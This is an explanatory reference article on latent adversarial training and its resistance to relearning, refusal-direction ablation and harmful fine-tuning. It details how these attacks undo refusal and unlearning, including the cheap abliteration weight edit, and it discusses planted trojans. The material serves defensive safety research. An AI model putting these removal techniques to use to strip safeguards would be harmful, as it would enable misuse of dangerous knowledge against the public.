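# Latent adversarial training and resistance to relearning and refusal removal

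## How models are trained to refuse or forget, and how that training is undone

Large language models acquire most of their knowledge in pretraining, by learning to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing. Some of that writing covers things developers would rather not pass on to every user. Before release, developers therefore train the model further, a step called fine-tuning, so that it declines harmful requests or, less commonly, loses a particular body of knowledge. The results hold up reasonably well when people can only type prompts, but much less well when someone can change the model itself. Latent adversarial training, which fine-tunes a model while an adversary disturbs its internal activations, is one proposed remedy, but researchers disagree about how well it works.

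### The residual stream

Nearly all of these models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token a vector, a long list of numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, and every layer reads it, computes something, and adds the result back in. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, write the step for the token at position $i$ in layer $l$ as

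$$\tilde{x}_i^{(l)} = x_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(l)}(x_{1:i}^{(l)}), \qquad x_i^{(l+1)} = \tilde{x}_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(l)}(\tilde{x}_i^{(l)})$$

Attention (Attn) brings in information from the current and earlier tokens, and the MLP, a small neural network, processes each position separately. The running vector $x_i$ is called the residual stream.

Activations are the values these vectors take while the model processes a particular text. Weights are the numbers that stay the same from one text to the next, and training changes only the weights. Someone can alter a model's behaviour from the inside by changing either.

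Many researchers also think that models represent concepts as directions in the space of activations, so that the further an activation reaches along a direction, the more strongly that concept is present. This hypothesis is useful, and an attack on refusal that takes little compute relies on it.

### Training a model to refuse

Refusal training shows a model harmful requests and makes it more likely to refuse them. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) pair each request with a refusal and a harmful completion. Their loss, the number that training minimizes, has a "toward" term that shrinks as the refusal becomes more probable and an "away" term that shrinks as the harmful completion becomes less probable. Because a model trained on this loss alone might start refusing everything, they also either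 mix in ordinary conversations or add a penalty when the model's predictions on such conversations drift from those of the original model.

Both terms concern which completion the model prefers. Neither one directly targets the knowledge that the harmful completion would draw on.

Refusal training works on plain requests. Arditi and colleagues tested 13 openly available chat models, from 1.8 billion to 72 billion parameters, on 100 harmful instructions, and the models refused nearly all of them. The well-known weakness is the jailbreak, a prompt worded or padded so that the model fails to refuse.

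Ordinary adversarial training tries to close that gap by using an attack algorithm during fine-tuning to find prompts that defeat the refusal, then training the model to refuse those prompts too. The search takes a lot of compute, since a single attack can require thousands of model evaluations (Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2024, *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*). The model can also remain open to kinds of attack that the training never included.

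### Training a model to forget

A model trained only to refuse still has the knowledge, so a successful jailbreak can extract it. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) argue in *The WMDP Benchmark* that unlearning would protect better against this. Unlearning is training meant to remove specific knowledge from a model while leaving its other abilities intact. If it works, a jailbreak can extract little of that knowledge.

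To measure this, they built WMDP (the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25% on average. Experts wrote the questions about knowledge closely related to the dangerous material or leading up to it, and left out anything they judged sensitive or subject to export controls. Li and colleagues take a low score as a sign that the model probably lacks the knowledge to help with misuse, but they don't take a high score as proof of danger, because a model may know the pieces but be unable to combine them.

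Gradient ascent is the simplest way to make a model unlearn. It reverses ordinary training by adjusting the weights to make the text in a forget set, a collection of documents that covers the unwanted knowledge, less probable. If $p$ is the probability the model gives to the text, the usual loss is $-\log p$, which grows without limit as $p$ approaches zero. Plain gradient ascent therefore has no natural stopping point and can badly damage the model's language in general. Sheshadri and colleagues instead use a loss based on $\log(1-p)$, so that the push to lower $p$ weakens once $p$ is small, and combine it with ordinary training on a retain set of harmless text.

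In practice, unlearning can damage abilities it was not meant to remove. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested eight methods of unlearning biology knowledge on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. The gradient-difference method, which combines ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set, lowered the model's WMDP score to chance. It also cut the model's score on MT-Bench, a test of conversational quality, from 0.78 to 0.13.

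Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), which Li and colleagues published along with WMDP, works on activations rather than on output probabilities. It picks a layer and a random vector $u$ of length one, holds that vector fixed, and trains the model so that every token of forget-set text produces an activation near $c \cdot u$, where $c$ is a chosen scale:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_{\text{forget}}}\left[\frac{1}{L}\sum_{t \in x} \lVert M_{\text{updated}}(t) - c\,u \rVert^2\right]$$

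Here $M_{\text{updated}}(t)$ is the activation of the model in training at token $t$, and $L$ is the number of tokens in the text. A retain loss of the same form keeps activations on harmless text close to those of the original model. The full loss is $\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}$, where $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two terms. The random vector carries no useful information for the rest of the network. Li and colleagues' experiments suggest that the answers fail because the later layers cannot process the enlarged activations well. Training changes the weights of only three layers.

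Li and colleagues report these percentages before and after RMU, with MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, as the check on general knowledge:

| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cyber | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7 → 31.2 | 44.0 → 28.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 |
| Yi-34B | 75.3 → 30.7 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 72.6 → 70.6 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8 → 34.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 | 68.2 → 67.1 |

RMU also removed a good deal of Zephyr's introductory knowledge of virology and computer security, a loss that does not show in the averages. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2024) describes the method as close to a switch that is very sensitive to keywords. Once a hazardous concept appears in a prompt, the activations for all the following tokens are disrupted too. RMU has nevertheless remained a standard point of comparison, and *Forget What Comes Next* (2026) counts it among the most widely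 used unlearning methods.

Li and colleagues found some evidence that RMU removes knowledge from a model rather than only blocking access to it. They trained linear probes, simple classifiers that try to read the right answer off the activations, and these did only slightly better than chance. An automated jailbreak search that broke the original Yi-34B in under 50 steps produced only gibberish from the unlearned version after 2,500. But the search covered just two prompts, a linear probe finds only information that is linearly readable, and neither test changes the weights. Li and colleagues also had doubts, remarking that with so few layers changed, RMU "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it".

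### Relearning

Che and colleagues use the term "model tampering" for attacks that change a model's activations or weights rather than its prompt. The tampering attack that matters most for unlearning is relearning, in which the attacker restores the removed knowledge by training the unlearned model a little further.

Very little fine-tuning is often enough to undo unlearning. Sheshadri and colleagues drew two passages at random from the forget set and trained on them up to 20 times. Scores on the biology and cyber parts of WMDP rose by an average of 15.7 percentage points across all the unlearned models they tested. Two passages can't contain the answers to hundreds of questions on other topics, so most of the recovered knowledge must have remained in the weights. Che and colleagues also found that fine-tuning could undo state-of-the-art unlearning within 16 steps.

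One proposed explanation for RMU's weakness, from *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026), is that its training signal has large components along the principal directions of the activations (roughly, the directions in which the activations vary most), and changes along those directions are easy to reverse.

### Directional ablation

Refusal has a shortcut that needs no further training at all. Arditi and colleagues ran each of their models on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and averaged the activations of each group at a given layer and token position. The difference of the two means,

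$$d = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmful}}|}\sum_{t \in D_{\text{harmful}}} x(t) \; - \; \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmless}}|}\sum_{t \in D_{\text{harmless}}} x(t),$$

gives a candidate for the refusal direction. They computed one for every layer and for each of several token positions after the instruction, kept the one that controlled refusal best on separate validation prompts, and divided it by its length to get a unit vector $r$. Directional ablation then removes from every activation whatever part of it lies along $r$:

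$$x' = x - r\,(r \cdot x)$$

Suppose the space had only two dimensions, with $r = (0.6, 0.8)$ and $x = (5, 10)$. Then $r \cdot x = 11$, and $x' = (5, 10) - (6.6, 8.8) = (-1.6, 1.2)$, which has no component along $r$. Arditi and colleagues remove this component at every layer and token position, so the model can no longer represent the direction in its residual stream.

An attacker can get the same effect permanently by editing the weights. This edit, commonly called abliteration, replaces every matrix $W$ that writes into the residual stream with $W - r\,r^{\mathsf{T}}W$, so no layer can write along $r$. Arditi and colleagues put the computing cost at under five dollars for a model with 70 billion parameters. The method requires examples of harmful requests but not of harmful answers.

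On HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, Qwen 7B complied with 7.0% of requests before the edit and 79.2% after it. Llama-2 7B went from zero to only 22.6% with its default system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation), but to 79.9% without one, and anyone with the weights can leave the system prompt out. General ability barely suffered, with MMLU scores changing by at most 1.4 points in the largest model of each of the five families, though scores on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, fell somewhat in all five.

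Arditi and colleagues also made models refuse harmless requests by adding the difference vector to the models' activations. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga might be dangerous.

Later researchers have kept the method, with adjustments. Yu and colleagues set the component along $r$ to its average value on harmless prompts, because setting it to zero hurt performance in their early experiments. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) applies the difference of means and the projection to the newer Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. It is less settled whether a single direction fully accounts for refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) finds distinct directions for different kinds of refusal.

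### Harmful fine-tuning, and who can do what

The older way to undo refusal is harmful fine-tuning, in which the attacker trains the model on examples of compliance with harmful requests. This can also take very little data. Che and colleagues cite work by Qi and others in which ten examples were enough to jailbreak GPT-3.5, whose weights OpenAI has never published. Unlike directional ablation, harmful fine-tuning requires harmful answers to train on. But Arditi and colleagues note that even harmless fine-tuning data can weaken a model's safeguards, so a customer may weaken them unintentionally.

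The attacks someone can attempt depend on their access to the model. Anyone who has the weights, whether the developer published them or they leaked, can attempt relearning, directional ablation and harmful fine-tuning. Someone using a fine-tuning service can upload training examples and query the resulting model, but cannot access its weights or activations. They can therefore attempt relearning and harmful fine-tuning, but not directional ablation.

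Li and colleagues suggest that the provider of a fine-tuning service could also apply unlearning after a customer fine-tunes the model and before serving it. A developer that publishes a model's weights can't do this to copies that others fine-tune, so any resistance must be built in before release.

### Measuring what comes back

Almost any safety training can be undone by enough further training, so calling a defence "robust" or "broken" means little without stating the attack budget, which is the data, training steps, compute and skill an attacker needs to reach a given level of recovery. These are hard to combine into one number. Two passages and 20 training steps is a small budget by any measure. Directional ablation takes little compute and no harmful answers, but it requires access to the weights and the skill to modify them.

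For unlearning, a convenient way to state the level of recovery is the share of the gap recovered:

$$\text{share recovered} = \frac{\text{score after attack} - \text{score after unlearning}}{\text{original score} - \text{score after unlearning}}$$

Che and colleagues' Llama 3 model originally scored 0.70 on the biology part of WMDP. RMU lowered the score to 0.26, and the most effective of their six tampering attacks raised it to 0.57, recovering about 70% of the loss (0.31 of 0.44). This percentage depends on how far the score fell in the first place. If unlearning had lowered the score only to 0.32, the same gain of 0.31 would have counted as 82%. For refusal, there is usually no comparable drop in score to reverse, and researchers instead report the attack success rate, which is the fraction of harmful requests that the model answers when attacked.

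These numbers reflect the difference between suppressing a capability and removing it. A suppressed capability remains in the weights but is not expressed, whereas restoring a removed one takes at least as much training as learning it from scratch. Sheshadri and colleagues start from the view that fine-tuning mostly suppresses capabilities, and the two-passage result supports this view, at least for the methods they tested.

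By this definition, an unlearned model should be compared with one that never had the knowledge. If both need the same training to acquire it, the unlearning removed it. Researchers can seldom afford to pretrain a second large model for this comparison, so they mostly judge by how fast the knowledge returns. A quick return is good evidence that the knowledge was only suppressed, but a slow one is harder to interpret because the defence may have made the model worse at learning anything. Of the eight methods Che and colleagues compared, TAR (Tamper Attack Resistance) withstood tampering best, and the strongest attack raised the model's score on the unlearned knowledge only from 0.28 to 0.36. But TAR had also lowered the model's conversational score from 0.78 to 0.12, and the model often struggled to write fluent text.

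## How latent adversarial training works

Where ordinary adversarial training attacks a model through its prompts, latent adversarial training (LAT) moves the attack inside the network. An optimization procedure, which researchers call the adversary, adds a vector to the model's activations partway through the computation. Training then adjusts the weights so that the model gives the wanted answer anyway. ("Latent" refers to the internal activations.)

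Activations are also easier to attack than prompts. A prompt consists of discrete tokens, so an attack algorithm has to try one substitution after another. Activations are continuous, so the algorithm can use the gradient of the loss to change them all at once in a direction that makes the model behave worse.

### From images to language models

By 2018, computer vision researchers were training image classifiers under perturbed activations. Jermyn (2022), in *Latent Adversarial Training*, proposed the technique as a safeguard against deceptive models. In the proposal, a simple procedure called the Surgeon edits the activations of the model in training, called the Agent, to make its loss large. Jermyn's example is a model that misbehaves only when it sees a valid solution to a hard cryptographic problem. A search over inputs would have to solve the problem to expose that behaviour, but a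 search over activations only has to find the internal change that a solution would cause.

Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, turned this into a working method for language models with up to 7 billion parameters. They split the network at a chosen layer. Call the part up to that layer $f_\theta$ and the rest $g_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for the weights. For training examples $x_i$ with wanted outputs $y_i$, the objective is

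$$\min_{\theta} \sum_i \; \max_{\lVert \delta_i \rVert \le \epsilon} \; \mathcal{L}\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i) + \delta_i),\; y_i\big)$$

For each example, the inner maximization searches for the perturbation $\delta_i$, of length at most $\epsilon$, that makes the loss on the desired output as large as possible. The outer minimization searches for weights that keep this loss low despite the perturbations. This version is untargeted because the adversary pushes the model away from the desired output without pushing it toward any particular alternative.

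Because the adversary perturbs activations directly, it can reach internal states that no prompt could produce. Casper and colleagues count this as an advantage, since those states may include failures that developers never thought to look for. But training can also waste effort on states that never occur. To limit this, the researchers clip each perturbed activation to the range of values seen in the current batch.

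Latent adversarial training was designed to prepare a model for unfamiliar inputs, not to stop tampering. It perturbs the model's activations during training only for that purpose, and its stated threat model excludes an attacker with access to them. Any resistance to relearning or directional ablation would be a side benefit.

In their experiments, Casper and colleagues first planted trojans (hidden behaviours that a specific trigger sets off) by poisoning the training data. They then trained each model further on clean data without the triggers. They compared LAT with adversarial perturbations of the input (of the token embeddings, for text) and with random perturbations of the activations.

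LAT worked best on images. On a measure covering the whole range of tradeoffs between ordinary accuracy and robustness, LAT produced a 68% greater improvement than input perturbations did, both for unfamiliar attacks and for trojans triggered by a small image patch. The advantage was 1.5% for trojans triggered by natural features of an image and about 1% for a text classifier.

Results with Llama-2 7B, a text generator, were mixed. The trojans were eight nonsense sentences, each tied to a keyword such as "alpha" or "bravo". LAT removed these same trojans better than embedding perturbations when the further training used one dataset of conversations, but worse when it used another. Under some settings, all three kinds of training made a trojan more entrenched. So the early evidence for language models was thin, and none of it concerned jailbreaks.

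### Steering towards a chosen answer

Casper and colleagues left a targeted version of latent adversarial training to future work, and Sheshadri and colleagues built one. *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* published both papers in 2025.

If the wanted output is a refusal, an untargeted adversary can succeed simply by turning the output into gibberish, and training against that perturbation may teach the model little about harmful requests. A targeted adversary has to make the model produce a specific unwanted answer, so targeted LAT requires examples of the unwanted behaviour, which untargeted LAT does not need.

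Write $y$ for the wanted answer to a request $x$ and $\tilde{y}$ for the unwanted one. The adversary keeps the weights fixed and chooses $\delta$, with $\lVert \delta \rVert_2 \le \epsilon$, to minimize

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{attack}} = -\log P_\theta(\tilde{y} \mid x, \delta) \;-\; \log\big(1 - P_\theta(y \mid x, \delta)\big)$$

The model's own loss has the same form with the two answers exchanged, plus a term for ordinary behaviour:

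$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{model}} = -\log P_\theta(y \mid x, \delta) \;-\; \log\big(1 - P_\theta(\tilde{y} \mid x, \delta)\big) \;+\; \mathcal{L}_{\text{benign}}$$

The probabilities depend on $\delta$ because the model computes them with the perturbation applied. Otherwise, the first two terms of the model's loss are the same as the "toward" and "away" terms of plain refusal training.

Sheshadri and colleagues compared targeted and untargeted LAT as defenses against jailbreaks. Untargeted LAT did about as well as targeted LAT or slightly worse against most attacks, and much worse against two others. But it reduced general performance less.

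### One training step

Suppose the batch contains a request for help stealing someone's identity. The wanted answer is a refusal, and the unwanted answer begins to give instructions. Sheshadri and colleagues used other language models to generate such examples: Mistral-7B for the requests, Zephyr-7B for the harmful answers and Llama-2 for the refusals.

The step starts with a search for a perturbation, using projected gradient descent. The model processes the request with the current $\delta$ added to its activations, and the program computes the attack loss for the two answers. It then computes the gradient of that loss with respect to $\delta$ and moves $\delta$ a little in the direction that lowers the loss. If this makes $\delta$ longer than $\epsilon$, the program shrinks it back to length $\epsilon$ without changing its direction. With a bound of 6, for instance, a perturbation of $(6,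 8)$, which has length 10, would shrink to $(3.6, 4.8)$. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) gives a full recipe that uses a bound of 6 and repeats the search step 16 times.

Sheshadri and colleagues perturb the residual stream at four layers spread roughly evenly through the network (layers 8, 16, 24 and 30 in the refusal experiments). They optimize the four perturbations together but bound each one separately. The perturbation at layer 8 also carries through to the later layers.

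The perturbation covers only the token positions of the request. The adversary and the model train on different answers, so the request is the part they share. The perturbation isn't applied to the answer tokens, but it affects them indirectly because they attend to the request.

Next, the program freezes $\delta$ and updates the weights to lower the model's loss. The 2026 recipe makes four updates for each round of search and runs for 500 training steps in all. It trains only LoRA adapters, small add-on matrices that change the model's behaviour while the original weights stay fixed.

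The benign term is the same safeguard against refusing everything as in plain refusal training, and the program always computes it without any perturbation. Sheshadri and colleagues mixed in ordinary conversations for Llama-2 and penalized drift from the original model's predictions for Llama-3. Their measure of drift is the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions:

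$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{benign}} = \mathrm{KL}\big[P_{\theta^*}(\cdot \mid x) \,\big\Vert\, P_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\big]$$

Here $\theta^*$ stands for the original weights. They generally got better results from the KL penalty. They guess that fine-tuning on conversations of lower quality than the model's own writing makes the model worse, whereas the penalty only keeps it close to its original behavior.

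*Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) uses a modified form of LAT to keep models from leaking information. It applies the adversary's perturbation only to the away term, not the toward term, and uses both fine-tuning and a KL penalty. It also drops a token from the away term once its log-probability falls below −5 (a probability of about 0.7%), so training does not keep lowering the probability of tokens that are already unlikely.

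### Adding LAT to existing methods

LAT builds on another training method. Adding it to refusal training is simple, because the loss stays the same and is just computed under attack. But in their main jailbreak experiments, Sheshadri and colleagues combined refusal training and LAT with adversarial perturbations of the token embeddings, so the results for their refusal models reflect all three together.

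Gradient ascent has no pairs of answers, only documents to forget. For a document with tokens $t_1, t_2, \dots$, the adversary looks for a perturbation that makes the document easier to predict:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{attack}} = -\sum_j \log P_\theta(t_j \mid t_{<j}, \delta)$$

The model then trains to make the same tokens improbable despite that help:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} = -\sum_j \log\big(1 - P_\theta(t_j \mid t_{<j}, \delta)\big)$$

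Training on text to retain continues as before, without a perturbation. A document isn't divided into a request and an answer, so the rule about request positions doesn't apply. The perturbation instead acts on the text that precedes each predicted token.

With RMU, the adversary and the model don't have exactly opposite objectives, because RMU's loss is defined on activations. The adversary again looks for a perturbation that makes the forget text easier to predict. The model is still trained on RMU's own forget loss, the squared distance between its activations and the fixed random vector $c\,u$, computed with the perturbation present. The perturbation that most helps the model recite a document may not be the one that moves its activations furthest from $c\,u$, so the adversary may miss the worst case for RMU's loss. Sheshadri and colleagues had the best results when they perturbed the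 activations just before the layer that RMU controls. When they perturbed activations two layers before it, they needed a smaller bound on the perturbation, because with a larger one the adversary kept the model from unlearning at all.

### Choosing the layers and the bound

LAT is hard to set up. Casper and colleagues found it less predictable than adversarial training on inputs and sensitive to the choice of layer. They got their best results by perturbing a single early layer (layer 3 of 24 in a text classifier, layer 4 of 32 in Llama-2). Sheshadri and colleagues usually got better results by perturbing several layers. The 2026 leak-prevention recipe perturbs four layers, at about 20%, 45%, 70% and 90% of the network's depth.

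The final layer is clearly a bad place for the adversary to act, because there it can push the activations straight towards any word, and no change to the earlier weights can prevent this. Jermyn therefore suggested keeping the adversary away from the last few layers, letting it change only a fraction of the activations in any layer, and limiting the size of each change. Current versions still limit the size but don't require the perturbation to be sparse.

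The size limit must be loose enough that the model learns something from the attack, but tight enough that the adversary doesn't always succeed. Nobody has a principled way to choose the exact value. Casper and colleagues say that a given $\epsilon$ is hard to interpret, and Sheshadri and colleagues chose theirs by trying a range of values. The two 2026 recipes use 6.0 and 2.0, but the first adversary isn't necessarily three times as strong as the second, because typical activation lengths differ between models and layers.

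A limit on the perturbation's length also treats every direction in activation space alike, although activations vary much more along some directions than others. Casper and colleagues tried scaling the perturbation by how much each neuron normally varies and saw no clear difference. Sheshadri and colleagues tried a related rescaling when making a model forget the Harry Potter books. The rescaling weakened the unlearning but did less damage to general ability.

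Training can also fail numerically. Sheshadri and colleagues had to mix in ordinary fine-tuning and handle invalid values (NaNs) to keep it stable. They could not stabilize training when they combined LAT with R2D2, an adversarial training method that searches for harmful prompts.

This affects how far to trust comparisons between LAT and other methods. Researchers who compare LAT with their own method, using LAT settings borrowed from another model, may well underestimate it. LAT's developers may overestimate it if they pick the settings that do best on the attacks they report.

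### What it costs

Each step of the inner search takes one forward and one backward pass through the network, the same as an ordinary weight update. One of the two 2026 recipes uses 16 search steps and 4 updates, and the other uses 8 search steps and 2 updates, so both average five pairs of passes per update. Training on benign data adds more passes.

Published estimates are somewhat higher. The first column of figures in the table below comes from Sheshadri and colleagues, who count total passes as a multiple of plain refusal training. The second comes from Yu and colleagues, who count forward and backward passes separately. Their method, ReFAT, needs no search because it removes the refusal direction during training.

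| Method | Multiple of refusal training | Forward / backward passes |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | 1 | 1 / 1 |
| Embedding perturbations | 9 | 11 / 11 |
| LAT | 9 (with embedding perturbations) | 11 / 11 |
| R2D2 | 6,558 | 2,566 / 6 |
| ReFAT | not tested | 1.5 / 1 |

Adding LAT to embedding perturbations did not raise the count, presumably because one search can adjust both kinds of perturbation in the same passes.

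Sheshadri and colleagues calculate that LAT needs over 700 times fewer passes than R2D2, while the figures from Yu and colleagues imply a ratio of about 117. The saving in computing time is smaller because R2D2 can run many of its passes in parallel. Sheshadri and colleagues estimate that LAT uses about 36 times fewer GPU hours, and each of their LAT runs took less than 12 hours on a single GPU. This is a modest expense for a developer who already fine-tunes models for safety, so cost is unlikely to be the main obstacle to using LAT.

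### A two-feature illustration

A toy model can show what LAT might change inside a network. It is an illustration, not evidence about any real model.

Suppose a harmful request produces an activation with two features, $h = (1, 0.8)$, and the model refuses if the score $w \cdot h$ is above zero. The vector $w$ always has length one, so training can't raise the score by making $w$ longer. The most damaging perturbation of a given length points opposite to $w$ and lowers the score by that length.

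Before LAT, let the model rely only on the first feature, so that $w = (1, 0)$. LAT with a bound of 1.2 would then favour a $w$ that draws on both, such as $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$. The scores are:

| | $w = (1, 0)$ | $w = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 1.0 (refuses) | 1.27 (refuses) |
| Worst perturbation of length 1.2 | −0.2 (complies) | 0.07 (refuses) |
| First feature set to zero | 0 (complies) | 0.57 (refuses) |
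| Ablation along the model's own $w$ | 0 (complies) | 0 (complies) |

Spreading the decision over both features protects the model from the perturbation and from an attacker who deletes the first feature. Robustness to perturbations can't improve much further, because the activation has length 1.28 and a longer perturbation can change the decision for any $w$ of length one.

An attacker who works out the new $w$ and ablates along it still succeeds. This is unavoidable in the toy model, because a model that withstands every perturbation of length $\epsilon$ must have a score greater than $\epsilon$. Ablation moves the activation by exactly the score, so it always falls outside the range that training covered. With the numbers above, it moves the activation by 1.27, just over the bound of 1.2.

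Unlike real networks, the toy model is a linear readout of two features. In a real network, an attacker estimates the refusal direction from averages, and the estimate may not match the direction the model uses. The toy model also leaves out harmless requests, which a real model has to keep answering. That requirement limits how freely training can change $w$.

### Why protection might extend to weight changes

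The attacks that worry developers of open models mostly change weights, but several researchers have noticed that changes to weights and to activations are related. Casper and colleagues write that, for someone with full access to a model, latent attacks "would simply be a form of parameter-efficient fine-tuning". The talk *Generalized Adversarial Training and Testing* treats small perturbations to activations as the same kind of test as small perturbations to weights made by fine-tuning on a few examples. It compares both to the safety margin of a building designed for five times its maximum load.

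The relation can be made more exact. The following derivation is this reference's own and does not come from a paper.

Take a matrix $W$ that writes into the residual stream just before the layer that LAT perturbs. For a given token it receives an input vector $a$ and adds $Wa$ to the stream. Fine-tuning changes the matrix to $W + \Delta W$, so it now adds $Wa + \Delta W a$. The extra part has length

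$$\lVert \Delta W\, a \rVert \;\le\; \lVert \Delta W \rVert \cdot \lVert a \rVert$$

where $\lVert \Delta W \rVert$ is the largest factor by which $\Delta W$ can stretch any vector. The later layers receive exactly what they would have received if an adversary had added $\delta = \Delta W a$. So if $\lVert \Delta W \rVert \cdot \lVert a \rVert$ is at most $\epsilon$, and the model gives the wanted answer under every perturbation up to length $\epsilon$, it still gives that answer after the weight change. With $\epsilon = 6$ and an input of length 60 (a made-up figure), this would cover any change for which $\lVert \Delta W \rVert$ is at most 0.1.

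Any layers between the changed matrix and the perturbed layer may magnify the shift, which would shrink the permitted change accordingly. Changes to several matrices also add up.

That is a real reason to expect some carry-over, but the conditions are demanding and current LAT doesn't meet them.

The argument applies only to weights before the perturbed layer, because changes to later weights alter the computation that was supposed to withstand the perturbation. Fine-tuning usually changes weights throughout the network. In a model trained with perturbations at layers 8, 16, 24 and 30, only those at layer 30 can protect against changes to all the earlier layers, and the shifts from 30 layers have accumulated there. None of the perturbations protect against changes to the layers after 30.

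LAT for refusals perturbs activations only at the tokens of the request. A weight change affects every token, so it also shifts activations in the answer, where training never applied a perturbation.

The shift may also be too large. An attacker doesn't have to stay within $\epsilon$ and can train for longer. If $\epsilon$ limits the combined perturbation of a whole request, as Sheshadri and colleagues' notation suggests, the shifts at all its tokens share that limit. With equal shifts at 100 tokens, each can be at most a tenth of $\epsilon$.

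The biggest gap is in the phrase "under every perturbation". Projected gradient descent finds a bad perturbation, but not necessarily the worst one, and only for requests in the training data. When the search fails, the ball may still contain perturbations that would succeed. A reader of Jermyn's post worried that this kind of training might push a model to scramble its internal computations so that the adversary can no longer find anything to attack. Casper replied that a model could do this actively only if it knew its own activations and could manipulate them. That seems right about deliberate concealment, but ordinary optimization could also produce weights that give the search misleading gradients, without the model having any such knowledge, and the training loss would be just as low.

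So the derivation doesn't settle the question, and experiments are needed. It suggests that protection will be strongest against small changes made early in the network, and it gives no reason to expect much protection against an attacker who trains for a long time.

### Related methods and use by developers

Several other methods train a model to behave well under perturbation, and they differ mainly in what they perturb. Some perturb token embeddings, the vectors that enter the first layer. One of these, continuous adversarial training, which Yu and colleagues include in their comparison, uses gradient descent to find the perturbations.

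LAT perturbs activations deeper in the network. *Same Question, Different Words* (2025) also does this, adapting LAT to make models less sensitive to how a user words a prompt. Vaccine, a defence against harmful fine-tuning, perturbs activations during safety training too. ReFAT perturbs only the direction that ablation removes, which takes little compute but prepares the model for a much narrower range of changes.

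A developer mainly worried about weight changes could perturb the weights directly instead of the activations. Sharpness-aware minimization does this by looking for weights at which the loss stays low even when the weights change slightly. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) reports work connecting this method to robust unlearning. The method still has the weakness of local search, because training tests only small changes of the kinds it can find.

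LAT appears to still be a research method, as a limited search found no developer that reports using it in a released frontier model. *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, describes protective measures that the Forum's members use or study. Its overview lists fine-tuning on refusals, reinforcement learning from human feedback and constitutional AI (training a model against a set of written principles) as examples of training that shapes a model's behaviour. It classes targeted unlearning as exploratory and warns that fine-tuning on small datasets may reverse it.

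Sheshadri and colleagues released research versions of open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The 2026 leak-prevention work used models of similar size, the largest being gemma-2-9b.

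## The case that it makes safety training harder to reverse

Sheshadri and colleagues aimed to remove unwanted behaviour more thoroughly, a more ambitious goal than Casper and colleagues' protection against unfamiliar inputs. Their argument starts from the view that ordinary fine-tuning leaves a model's unwanted capabilities in place and only discourages their use. A model's activations represent concepts more abstractly than its input does, so an adversary that perturbs the activations can produce unwanted behaviour directly, without the prompt that would normally trigger it. To withstand such an adversary, the model has to change the internal computations that produce the behaviour. If it does, someone who later tampers with the model should find less of the capability left to restore.

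### What ordinary fine-tuning leaves behind

Several lines of research support the idea that fine-tuning can suppress a capability without removing it. Sheshadri and colleagues cite Jain and others, who compared fine-tuning to a "wrapper" around a stable set of capabilities. Casper and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers restored dormant capabilities by fine-tuning a model on a few examples or by pruning it (deleting some of its weights). The pruning results are especially strong evidence, because deleting weights can't teach a model anything. Casper and colleagues argue that capabilities persist because fine-tuning directly supervises only a model's behaviour, so the loss doesn't reward the model for losing a capability it has already stopped using.

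Researchers still disagree about how general this is. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025) reports that some recent work finds fine-tuning does meaningfully change capabilities and internal representations.

The claim that fine-tuning changes only a shallow wrapper can't hold for all fine-tuning, because LAT is itself fine-tuning and would have the same limit. The case for LAT depends on a narrower claim, that a shallow change is enough to make the ordinary refusal loss low. Once the model has made that change, the gradient shrinks towards zero and training stops driving deeper changes.

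### Attacking concepts instead of words

People can phrase a harmful request in countless ways. If the model represents all of them with similar activations, one perturbation can stand in for many prompts. Arditi and colleagues' steering experiment is consistent with this, since adding a single vector made a model refuse to discuss yoga.

Casper and colleagues call a latent attack a relaxation of an input attack, meaning that the adversary can do everything a prompt could do and more. Suppose that a hidden trigger turns the request $x$ into $x'$, with the same number of tokens. With $f_\theta$ again standing for the network up to the perturbed layer, the trigger changes the activations there by

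$$\delta_{\text{trigger}} = f_\theta(x') - f_\theta(x)$$

A trigger shifts the activations $f_\theta(x)$ by some vector, and an adversary that adds the same vector directly gives the later layers the same input. So a model that behaves well under every perturbation up to length $\epsilon$ also behaves well under every trigger that shifts its activations by no more than $\epsilon$, including triggers nobody has thought of.

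This guarantee has much the same gaps as the bound on weight changes, because it relies on an imperfect search and covers only shifts within $\epsilon$ at the perturbed tokens.

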